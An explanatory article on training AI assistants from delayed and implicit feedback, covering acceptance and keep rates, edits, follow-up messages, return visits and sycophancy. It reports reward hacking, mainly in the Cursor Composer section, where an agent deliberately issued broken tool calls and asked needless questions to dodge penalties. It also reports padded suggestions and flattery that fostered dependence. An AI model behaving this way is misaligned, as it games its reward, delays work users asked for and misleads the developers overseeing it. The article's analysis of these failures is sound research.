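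Shaping also doesn't shorten the wait, because it still needs *R*, the real outcome. A developer who wants to avoid the wait might replace *R* with the value model's last prediction. With the fooled model, the conversation would score 0.9 instead of 0, and the assistant would learn to sound confident. Anderson and colleagues point out that shaping helps to assign credit for a goal but doesn't help to choose the goal. If *R* is a thumbs-up, for example, shaping will train the assistant to earn thumbs-ups more efficiently.

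The potential can be something other than a predicted outcome. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025), a model guesses what type of user the assistant is talking to, and a turn gets a reward if it makes the guess more accurate. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies shaping to verifiable outcomes instead of conversation ratings, and gives the last turn the part of the final reward that earlier turns haven't received.

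### Comparing whole conversations

A developer can also compare two complete conversations, including what happened afterwards, and train the assistant to prefer the one with the better outcome, without dividing the credit. Anderson and colleagues consider this the most expensive approach because someone has to collect the outcomes over time.

Luck is also a problem. Suppose one way of giving advice succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. If the developer compares one user from each group, the two will have the same outcome half the time. In two-fifths of the remaining pairs, the user who got the worse advice will have the better outcome. These errors average out over many pairs, but any single comparison is weak evidence.

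A simulation can remove much of this luck by starting every attempt from the same point. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) does this with a simulated food wholesaler that a model runs for 90 days. If the model fails to deliver a customer's full order, the customer orders less in the following weeks. Acting on such delayed effects is hard even for the best current models. Only three of the 16 models tested made more money on average than a simple fixed buying rule.

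Bansal and colleagues first tried rewarding single decisions about restocking onions. The model's scores on those decisions rose, but profit over the 90 days fell. Onions share trucks, storage and cash with everything else, and the reward didn't account for that.

They then restored the business to a recorded morning between days 60 and 85 and had the model continue four times, with the same future random events each time. A continuation earned 1 if it made more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. Training reinforced every decision in the winning continuations, so nobody had to work out which decisions had mattered. If one continuation in four won, it received a weight of +3 and the others received −1. Half the time, all four won or all four lost, and that morning contributed nothing to training.

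In 12 test runs on a business that the model had not seen in training, the average loss fell from $5,984 before training to $4,495 after it. The difference could be due to chance (its standard error is $1,133). The change in behaviour was clearer, with the model cancelling its protection against short deliveries 5.8 times per run before training and once per run after it.

The researchers also tried using profit in dollars as the reward. A crashed run counted as a loss of $65,000, so one crash made the other three continuations look excellent, even when they had done badly. The yes-or-no reward avoids this, but it ignores the size of a loss. It could favour a plan that usually wins by a little and occasionally ends in disaster, just as the single comparisons favoured the blunt message to the sister.

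A developer can't observe how the same real user would have fared over the same period with a different version of the assistant. Simulated users make that comparison possible, but the developer then has to rely on the simulator. With real users, the developer has to assign versions at random and collect enough outcomes for chance differences between the groups to average out.

### Training on events in the real world

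Some language models already learn from real outcomes that arrive late, mostly by forecasting public events. *Future-as-Label* (2026) has a model make a prediction using only the information available at the time, then scores it once the outcome is known. The paper reports substantial improvements in accuracy and in calibration (how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen). *FutureWorld* (2026) turns this into a continuous process. It collects possible future events from public sources, asks an agent for their probabilities, and assigns rewards when the answers are known.

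By the time the outcome arrives, the developer may have updated the model, so the stored prediction is no longer what it would write. The longer the wait, the more the old and current models are likely to differ. A common correction weights each old answer by how likely the current model is to produce it, divided by how likely the old model was. For long answers, these ratios can become extreme. If each of 100 words is 5% more likely under the current model, the whole answer gets a weight of about 130. Bansal and colleagues instead apply the ratio separately to each word or part of a word and cap it at 4, which keeps the weights stable but makes the correction only approximate.

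Outcomes are much easier to learn from when an assistant makes forecasts than when it gives advice. A prediction about an election normally has no effect on the result, so the result is a fair test of the prediction. Advice is meant to affect what happens. If an assistant drafts a message to a user's sister and she replies warmly, her reply is only weak evidence that the draft helped, because she might have replied warmly anyway.

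## What do acceptances, edits and follow-up messages say about quality?

When a user accepts a suggestion, edits a draft or replies to an answer, the developer gets feedback within seconds or hours without having to ask for it. Popular assistants collect so much of this feedback that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has trained and released new versions of a model several times a day. But the behaviour is hard to interpret. People accept code they haven't checked, rewrite drafts that helped them, and praise answers that developers don't want to encourage. Whether people keep the text after they have had time to test it is usually better evidence of quality than whether they accepted it.

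### From a keypress to a record

Code editors show an AI suggestion in grey at the cursor. The programmer accepts it by pressing Tab, and rejects it by pressing Escape or typing something else. The tool's developer also has to decide how to count no response. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection when ten seconds pass without a Tab, even if the programmer was interrupted. Pilot studies for *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) found that rejections within 0.3 seconds were blind dismissals, which are not evidence of the code's quality.

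The software can also check what happens to text after the user accepts it. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, did this for about 2,000 users of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The table shows the average share of accepted suggestions that users had left alone. "Mostly unchanged" means they had changed less than a third of the text.

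| Time since acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

More than a third of accepted suggestions had changed within half a minute, though most of the changes were small. Cursor has a similar measure, the Keep Rate, for agents that edit whole projects. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, defines it as the share of an agent's code that remains in the user's project after fixed intervals.

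### How Cursor rewards a suggestion

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change whenever they type or move the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate how a reward can teach this. The model earns 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows none. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

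0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The developer judged that one acceptance makes up for three rejections, so a suggestion is worth showing only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. This ratio is a judgement because acceptance records don't measure how much a distraction harms the user.

Cursor trains the model by letting it vary its choices at random and reinforcing the ones that earn high rewards. Each training step requires choices made by the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each new version to users and gathers fresh data before the next step. The release and data gathering take one and a half to two hours.

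The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) shows that the total number accepted hardly changed. If users had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, a figure chosen for illustration, the results would look like this:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
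| Rejected | 700 | 487 |
| Total reward | 50 | 106 |

The reward doubles, almost entirely because users see fewer unwanted suggestions. That helps them concentrate, but it doesn't mean the model is contributing more code. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of a suggestion, so users may have accepted more or less text than before.

The size of suggestions matters because an acceptance rate is easy to inflate. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a tool could cut each suggestion in half and show the halves one after the other. Suppose users accept 30 of 100 whole suggestions. If the suggestions are split, users accept 30 of 100 first halves and then nearly all of the 30 second halves, so the rate rises from 30% to about 46% even though they accept no more code.

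GitHub ran into a milder form of this problem. According to its article *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, which could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and keep, and reports that a newer model increased this number by 20%. But an early version trained by reinforcement learning wrote overlong suggestions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

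### What an acceptance can mean

Ziegler and colleagues also asked Copilot users how productive they felt. Of all the usage measures, acceptance rate predicted the answers best, but the correlation was only 0.24, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in their answers. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after 30 seconds had a correlation of 0.06, and the share still unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of zero.

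Ziegler and colleagues explain that a suggestion can be valuable as a template to tinker with, even if little of it survives. The way they calculated persistence may also have contributed, because someone who accepts only a few obvious suggestions will keep nearly all of them, and so have a high persistence rate, without getting much help. When the researchers divided the number of surviving suggestions by the number shown instead of the number accepted, the correlation after ten minutes was 0.17.

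Acceptance also depends on who is working and when. American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends. That is a relative increase of about 11%, almost as large as the 12% improvement in acceptance that GitHub reports for its newer model. A developer who tried one version on Friday and another on Saturday could therefore mistake an effect of timing for an improvement in the model.

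A person in a hurry may accept code without judging it. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that programmers often accept a suggestion to see it with syntax highlighting, then delete it or check it later. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 96% of developers said they didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it.

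Some people accept code because they trust the tool. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) found that respondents who typically accepted more lines at once felt more productive. The researchers don't know how much of that code respondents kept unchanged. These scientists may have received better suggestions or just trusted the tool more.

Mozannar and colleagues compared acceptance with measured speed. They gave 243 people, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete short programming tasks, either with one of several models or without AI. People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

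| Model | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Time per task, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 10 seconds more |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 64 seconds less |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 78 seconds less |

Users accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b least often, yet seemed to finish tasks faster with it than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b. These times combine people who used autocomplete with people who used a chat window. Persistence agreed better with the times than acceptance did, since accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 stayed in the code over the next minute more often than those from CodeLlama-7b.

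This evidence from three old models is suggestive. The difference between 5% and 9% and the 64-second saving could both be due to chance. Still, the two studies are consistent if acceptance mostly reflects how people feel about a tool, while survival depends more on whether the code was useful. METR's 2025 trial showed that people can feel more productive without being more productive.

### How long should the text survive?

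Accepting a suggestion takes one keypress. Ten minutes later, the programmer may have read the code, run it and seen whether it works, so leaving it in place is a better-informed choice. Any check of whether the code is still there must come late enough for the programmer to have tried it, but early enough that changes still reflect the suggestion's quality. Ziegler and colleagues expect that accepted text eventually becomes part of the code, which people change for all sorts of reasons.

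Over the following months, people change code mostly for reasons other than fixing bugs. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed nearly 650,000 lines of human and AI code in 215 open-source projects for at least five months. Of the later changes to AI code, 38.3% improved or extended it and 35.6% fixed bugs, and the figures for human code were similar. When someone rewrites a line to add a feature, the original may have been perfectly good.

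Survival figures also depend on whether researchers count lines or contributions. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a project with 100 contributions. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. In that project, 91% of the lines have changed but only 1% of the contributions have.

In a follow-up published in November, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same researchers varied nine such choices. In 15 of 22 analyses, people modified code by Devin, an agent that works largely alone, sooner than human code. That number fell to three when the researchers accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. A developer who compares two assistants by how long their code survives should therefore choose the unit, the delay and the definition of a change before looking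 at the results.

Text in an abandoned project stays unchanged because nobody looks at it again. A message can't change once the user has sent it, so the useful measurement is how much of the assistant's draft the user sent.

### Learning from edits

Edits can show what a user wanted as well as how much they changed. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRELUDE, a framework that treats editing as a burden on the user and measures it by edit distance. This is the smallest number of words or word pieces that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the assistant's draft into the final text.

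Their algorithm, CIPHER, tries to lower this cost without retraining the model:

1. It finds earlier tasks similar to the new one, and retrieves the preferences it inferred from them, such as "bullet points" or "informal".
2. It adds those preferences to the instructions for the new draft.
3. If the user still makes more than minor changes, a language model proposes a preference that would explain them, and CIPHER stores it for next time.

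Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds of summarising documents and another 200 of writing emails, and its drafts needed less editing than those from the methods they compared it with. But GPT-4 played the user, and it edited a draft only if it judged that the draft didn't meet a preference the researchers had chosen, so the test was designed to make every edit a sign of failure.

Real edits can also be signs of engagement. A user who likes a draft message to their sister might add a childhood memory that the assistant couldn't have known about. Another user might find the draft so stilted that they abandon it and phone their sister instead. PRELUDE treats an unedited draft as one the user kept as it was, so it would record a perfect result for the second user unless the software could tell that they had abandoned the draft.

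Edit distance also measures effort better than importance. Deleting "not" from "I'm not angry with you" takes one edit and reverses the message, while a new greeting and sign-off might take eight edits and change very little.

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to training the model itself. They use each edit in three ways: as evidence that the user prefers the new text to the old, as an example for the model to imitate, and as a penalty. They prove that which use works best depends on the user, the data and the model. On two tasks adapted from PRELUDE, a combination did better than any one alone.

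### Reading the next message

Users often give feedback on an answer in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations from two public collections and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. Users rarely praised the answer. More often, they rephrased their request, said the answer was wrong, explained how to correct it, or asked for something missing.

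One simple way to score such a message is to look for keywords. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gives −1 for words such as "incorrect" or "redo", and up to +1 for words such as "thanks" or "continue". It shrinks the score if the user seems to have changed the subject, and compares the score with that user's running average so that habitual politeness counts for less.

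Other systems have a language model read the message, but they differ in how they score users who simply move on. *WildReward* (2026) classes "Okay, next question" as neutral, a 3 out of 5. Heule and Katz consider moving on to the next feature a strong sign that the agent did its job. The instructions in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) list moving on as positive, but also tell the model to lean towards negative if a message sounds neutral. The same message could therefore count for or against an answer. *WildReward* also lets the model judge the answer directly in unclear cases, and the score then no longer comes from the user.

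Feedback is hard to detect, let alone score. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Today's models are probably better at this, but even the researchers who labelled the conversations by hand sometimes disagreed.

A complaint can also be a new request. If a user asks for a chart and then writes "Could you label the y-axis?", the first chart may have been what they asked for. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite criticised answers using the user's feedback, and also answer the original requests from scratch. A reward model given only the original request scored the rewritten answer above the from-scratch one 19% of the time. When the model was also given the feedback, the figure rose to 48%. Much of the feedback seems to have changed the task, so it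 was weak evidence that the first answer had failed.

Training on the rewritten answers had mixed results. One small model trained on rewritten answers from one of the two collections scored 6.86 on a test of short questions, compared with 6.38 when trained on the answers written from scratch. On a test of longer, more complex requests, it scored 23.38, compared with 27.97. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer requests were already clear, and that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it worse at following clear instructions.

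By contrast, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear gains, measured user by user, from training on users' follow-ups together with their long-term conversation history. The two results are compatible, since a correction can reflect one person's preferences well but not everyone's.

Training on users' praise can reward a model for breaking its safety rules. In one of the collections that Liu and colleagues studied, many of the messages that led to praise were attempts to get around those rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue.

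Counting replies without reading them is even riskier. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) describes an early experiment in which rewarding a chatbot whenever the user replied produced more controversial messages than any other signal tested, possibly because users tend to answer provocative messages. A signal that combined conversation length with signs of joy cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

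A long conversation does not mean that the assistant is failing, either. In June 2026, about a third of one-message conversations with Cursor's cloud agents led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five conversations of 12 or more turns. Of the pull requests from one-message conversations, 67% were merged, compared with 59% of those from the long ones. Roughly 22% of one-message conversations therefore ended in merged code, compared with at least 47% of the long ones. People may have used one-message conversations for quick questions, so the extra turns did not necessarily cause the difference.

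### Training an agent on live use

Cursor has used both whether edits survive and users' follow-up messages to judge Composer, its programming agent, which edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company trained Composer on live use in 2026. Cursor collects billions of words and word pieces from people using the current version, converts their responses into rewards, adjusts the model, and runs tests to catch any decline. It can then release a new version as often as every five hours.

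In a comparison with live users, edits by the agent's new version persisted 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often. The company that makes the agent published these figures without sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. If the changes are relative, a 10% rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would have fallen to about 9.7%. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which could have made users happier even if its code was no better.

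Training also taught Composer to exploit two flaws in the reward. Composer acts through tool calls, which are instructions to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken call. Composer learned to issue broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a task has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, so a broken call that earns 0 is better. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the average for a real attempt.

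The second flaw involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking a question instead of writing it. Some questions are useful, but the reward didn't penalise unnecessary ones, and the agent began to edit much less. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the agent and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate. Scoring inaction at zero suits Cursor Tab because its users haven't asked for anything, but Composer's users have asked for work, which a needless question delays.

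Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it. That is true of broken calls and needless questions, which users notice at once, but less true of faults that users like or can't see. Code that hides an error instead of fixing it will stay in the project until the error causes trouble, but Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour.

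## Does a return visit show that the last conversation was worth having?

Someone who finds out after a week that an assistant gave poor advice can stop using it. Return visits therefore reflect consequences that appear too late to affect whether users accept or edit a response. They take no extra effort to collect and cover every user, including the many who never rate anything. But people can come back out of habit, for flattery, or because the assistant failed the first time.

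OpenAI said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it tracks how regularly people come back and takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It also said it cares more about whether users do what they came for than about clicks or time spent.

A single return visit is weak evidence that the last conversation was worth having, because people's earlier conversations and current needs also affect whether they come back. Suppose half of all conversations are good, and 65% of users return within a week of a good one and 55% within a week of a bad one. A return then raises the chance that the last conversation was good only from 50% to 54%. Returns are more useful for comparing two versions of an assistant across thousands of randomly assigned users, provided people return because the assistant is valuable to them.

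### Choosing to visit but not when to stop

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

In their model, a user has two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. The deliberate self thinks ahead and decides whether to visit at all, but once there, it can leave only when the impulsive self isn't engaged. The model describes feeds of posts and videos, but the items could also be an assistant's replies. It has four quantities:

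- *v* is the average value of a reply while the user still has a use for more.
- *W* is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead of reading a reply.
- *q* is the chance, after each reply, that the user still has a use for another.
- *p* is the chance that a reply draws the user into the next one automatically, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness.

On average, the user reads 1/(1 − *q*) replies that they have a use for, then *p*/(1 − *p*) more that they don't. The expected net value of a visit is

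(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*),

and the deliberate self stays away if this is negative. In the table, *v* is 3 and *q* is 0.5. The last column assumes that *W* varies evenly between 0 and 3 across the population.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Replies per visit | Net value if *W* = 1 | Share of people who visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 40% |
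| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 11 | −5 (stays away) | 18% |

As moreishness rises from 0 to 0.8, visits become three times as long, while their value to a user with *W* = 1 falls from 4 to 0. If moreishness rises slightly further, that user stops visiting. A developer would get no warning of this from the length of the user's visits or from the total number of replies read across the population, which stays constant in this example. But the share of people who visit falls steadily. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms look at how many people visit and how often, as well as how long they stay.

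The number of visits is informative here because the model assumes that the deliberate self decides whether to visit and can predict what a visit will be worth. That assumption doesn't hold for someone who opens an assistant by reflex when bored. Even when it does hold, a visit shows only that its expected value is above zero. A user with *W* = 1 comes back just as reliably at a moreishness of 0.75 as at 0, but gets a quarter of the benefit.

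### Inferring value from the timing of returns

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, allow for impulsive returns and try to separate them from the rest by their timing. In their model, every visit temporarily raises the rate of later visits. If *s* is the time since a past visit, that visit adds

*α*₁*β*₁e^(−*β*₁*s*) + *α*₂*β*₂e^(−*β*₂*s*)

to the current rate. Here *α*₁ is the number of extra visits that the past one will trigger through impulse, *α*₂ is the number it will trigger because it was valuable, and *β*₁ and *β*₂ determine how quickly each effect fades. The crucial assumption is that impulse fades faster, so *β*₁ is larger than *β*₂.

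Most of their simulations set *β*₁ to 4 and *β*₂ to 1. If the unit of time is a day, only 2% of impulsive extra visits come more than a day later, compared with 37% of value-driven ones. If a conversation triggers equal numbers of both, about 95% of the extra visits after the first day are value-driven.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions and with enough data, their method will separate the two effects whenever they fade at different speeds. In simulations, recommending items by their estimated value gave the user as much value as possible. Recommending by engagement gave only about half as much once value and moreishness conflicted even slightly. When the two effects faded equally fast, the method could not distinguish what the user valued from what they found moreish.

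These tests used data generated by the model, so they check its mathematics but not its psychological assumptions. They also used a lot of data. The test that varied the fading speeds simulated about a million visits by one user, so a developer would have to pool data from many similar people. The proof also assumes that what users see on a visit does not depend on when they came before, but conversations with an assistant often continue from the last one.

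The bigger problem is that the mathematics only separates fast effects from slow ones. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slow ones reflect value, and they leave long-term addiction out of the model. They cite evidence that value and long-term retention tend to go together, and expect the method to point in the right direction on average. But if an assistant creates an attachment that lasts for months without helping anyone, the method will count the resulting visits as value.

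### Wanting without liking

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting things they enjoy less and less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether friendly AI has this effect.

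The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They added a steering vector, which is a set of numbers, to the model's internal activity. Depending on its strength and sign, the vector makes the model warmer and more personal or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths, to emotional topics or debates about government policy, and to a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations.

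People rated the model on 0-to-100 scales after each conversation and rated their attachment to it every week. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones.

| Outcome | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | 11 points |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 points |
| Helpful, average over the month | 0.2 points (no detectable difference) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points |
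| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after the month | 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

People liked the warmer versions more at first, but most of that advantage disappeared. Sadness at the end of the week grew for everyone, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. The warmer versions also improved mood more right after a conversation, but that benefit shrank over the month and did not lead to better emotional or social health.

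Topics produced a similar conflict. People who discussed emotional matters relied on the model 8.6 points more than those who debated policy, and were 7.5 points more inclined to seek AI companionship later. But their emotional health was slightly worse at the end, by 0.06 standard deviations. If stated intentions predict behaviour, a developer who maximised return visits would favour emotional conversations, even though they did slightly less good.

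The trial could not observe voluntary returns because the researchers paid people to come every weekday. Sadness at the end of the week is also an imperfect measure of wanting, and most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. The researchers also tested behaviour by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. 44% did so, but the warmer and colder versions did not differ significantly on average.

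Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. They sorted people into four groups by whether wanting and liking rose or fell, so about 25% would have landed in this group if both had moved at random. In the randomised comparison, which is more informative, warmer models increased the group's share by about four percentage points, or roughly one extra person in 23.

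The result for future companionship also raises doubt about judging an assistant by return visits. Li and colleagues argue that repeated choices may reflect the effects of earlier exposure as well as what people originally wanted. Users can return more often because the assistant met a need or because it increased that need.

### Coming back for agreement

Flattery can make people want to return while leaving them less able to solve their problem. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two, people imagined a conflict in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant over eight turns.

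In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic assistant were 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. In the imagined conflicts, willingness to make amends fell by 28% and 21%. In an exploratory analysis of the messages people wrote to the other person, 50% of those written after a sycophantic reply contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 75% of the others.

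People nevertheless rated the sycophantic assistant's answers as better and trusted it more. In the live experiment, they also rated themselves more likely to return to it with similar questions, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, or about 13%. Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not protect them from its influence.

Such an assistant could cause the user who has quarrelled with a sister to come back. The user feels supported and doesn't apologise. A week later the user returns for help with the next angry message, and a dashboard would count that visit as a sign of loyalty.

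Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do after one conversation, so the experiments don't show that flattered users return more often. The experiments also had no neutral assistant for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement, so part of the gap may come from criticism driving people away. In the live experiment, nobody established who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, although that wouldn't explain the results for the imagined conflicts.

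### When success ends the visits

A user whose television works has no reason to ask about televisions again for years. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Fewer visits can also mean that someone has had enough for now. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses a model of recommendations in which good sessions make people return sooner but extended use reduces their interest.

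Suppose 20% of users whose problem was solved come back within a week, all with something new. Of those whose problem was not solved, 45% come back to try again and 5% with something new.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 80% | 60% |
| Users who return | 26% | 32% |
| Users who return with a new task | 17% | 14% |

B looks better on total returns because it leaves more people with unfinished tasks, but A is ahead when only new tasks are counted. A language model could separate new tasks from unfinished ones in most cases by comparing the new request with the old conversation. A second message to the same sister would be hard for it to classify, because it might mean that the first message failed or that the two are talking again.

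Counting new tasks doesn't detect dependence, because someone who can no longer choose a restaurant or answer an email without asking an assistant also brings it new tasks all day.

### Separating value from habit

Suggesting a break can reveal whether impulse was keeping someone in a conversation. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the suggestion gives the deliberate self a chance to leave. If many people stop as soon as they see it, the content was probably moreish. In August 2025, OpenAI began showing reminders during long ChatGPT sessions, asking whether it was a good time for a break. Some people would have stopped at that point anyway, so to measure the effect of such reminders, a developer should show them to a random half of the users who qualify.

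A developer could test returns with a longer break by asking volunteers to stay away for several days, then seeing who comes back and for what. If Agarwal and colleagues are right about how impulse fades, little of it will be left by then. Attachment may last longer, and missing the assistant could even strengthen it, so a return after a break is better evidence against a passing impulse than against dependence.

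Developers can also ask users how much time they would like to spend with the assistant and compare that with the time they actually spend. In the earlier example with a moreishness of 0.75, the user wants two replies and reads five. Developers can also survey users right after a visit. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit up to a point and then falls, Kleinberg and colleagues would conclude that the content is valuable but hard to leave. They warn against minimising regret alone, because people who never visit have no regret. Users' own judgement is also unreliable when an assistant flatters them, since the people who had talked to a sycophantic assistant thought well of it.

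The most direct test of an assistant's overall value is randomised withdrawal, in which the developer asks a random half of a group of regular users to stop using it for a month, then compares the two groups' work, relationships and well-being. Kleinberg and colleagues cite similar experiments on social media, where people who stopped did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. Neither the steering trial nor the earlier four-week chatbot trial can show whether people are better off with an assistant than without one, because neither randomly assigned anyone to go without.

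The results could distinguish wanting the assistant from benefiting from it. If people in the withdrawal group say they miss the assistant but do just as well without it, their earlier visits are poor evidence of value. If their work suffers or a quarrel drags on, the visits were probably worthwhile. The developer should take these measurements late in the month, because the first few days may mostly reflect a disrupted routine.

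The people who depend most on an assistant may refuse to give it up, as some programmers refused to work without AI in METR's second experiment, and others will quietly switch to a competitor. By the 16/*d*² rule, detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people in each group, which makes the test too slow and expensive to run on every new version. A developer could run it occasionally and check whether the users who return most are also the ones who lose most when they stop using the assistant.

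## What does each measure cost, and whose feedback does it miss?

A month-long withdrawal experiment is among the most expensive ways to judge an assistant, and a thumbs-up button is among the cheapest. But in published figures, users react to fewer than 3% of answers, and those who do may be happier or angrier than the rest. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct the resulting non-response bias. A developer can get a more accurate picture by choosing a few hundred users at random and contacting them persistently than by relying on thousands of volunteers, though each answer costs far more.

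### Money, time and privacy

The table gives rough judgements for a developer whose assistant already has many users.

| Measure | Money | User time | Delay | Engineering | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary sampling | Low, unless users are paid | Seconds per question, plus the interruption | None | Moderate: random timing, stored probabilities | Records feelings during a live conversation |
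| Implicit signals | Low | None | Seconds to hours | Moderate to high: behaviour needs interpreting | Broad logging that users may not notice |
| End-of-conversation rating | Very low | About a second | None | Low | May share the whole conversation |
| Hindsight simulation | Computing, and more for human judges | None | Minutes to hours | High: the simulator needs testing | Low with invented users, higher with real ones |
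| Task-outcome check | Low for code, high for expert review | Usually none | Seconds to months | High: each kind of task needs its own check | May need outside records, such as grades |
| Follow-up survey | Moderate to high | Minutes | Days to weeks | Moderate | Links a past conversation to later life |
| Return visits | Very low | None | Days to months | Low | Requires recognising the same person for weeks |

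A rating needs only a button and somewhere to store the result. Task-outcome checks take more work because different tasks need different checks. A test that runs code, for example, can't show whether a customer received a refund. Hindsight simulation saves users' time but requires computing power. If each simulated outcome cost 1 cent, twenty outcomes for each of 10,000 conversations would cost $2,000, not including the cost of checking whether the simulator was realistic. Follow-up emails cost almost nothing to send, so most of the expense is persuading people to answer.

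Even a thumbs-up reduces a user's privacy. Sharma and colleagues note that when Claude.ai users rate a conversation, they share it with Anthropic, which keeps it longer than ordinary conversations. Someone who has just discussed a divorce has a good reason not to rate the conversation, so ratings may miss many of the most personal conversations.

### How few people answer

Published response rates are hard to compare because some are shares of messages and others are shares of people or conversations. For example, Cider Chat users in *Reading Between the Lines* rated 0.6% of turns, but 2% of conversations had at least one rated turn. Users of Asta, a set of AI tools for scientific research, pressed a thumbs button on fewer than 2% of reports, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports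 votes on 2.5% of the 27,587 comments that an AI reviewer made on research papers.

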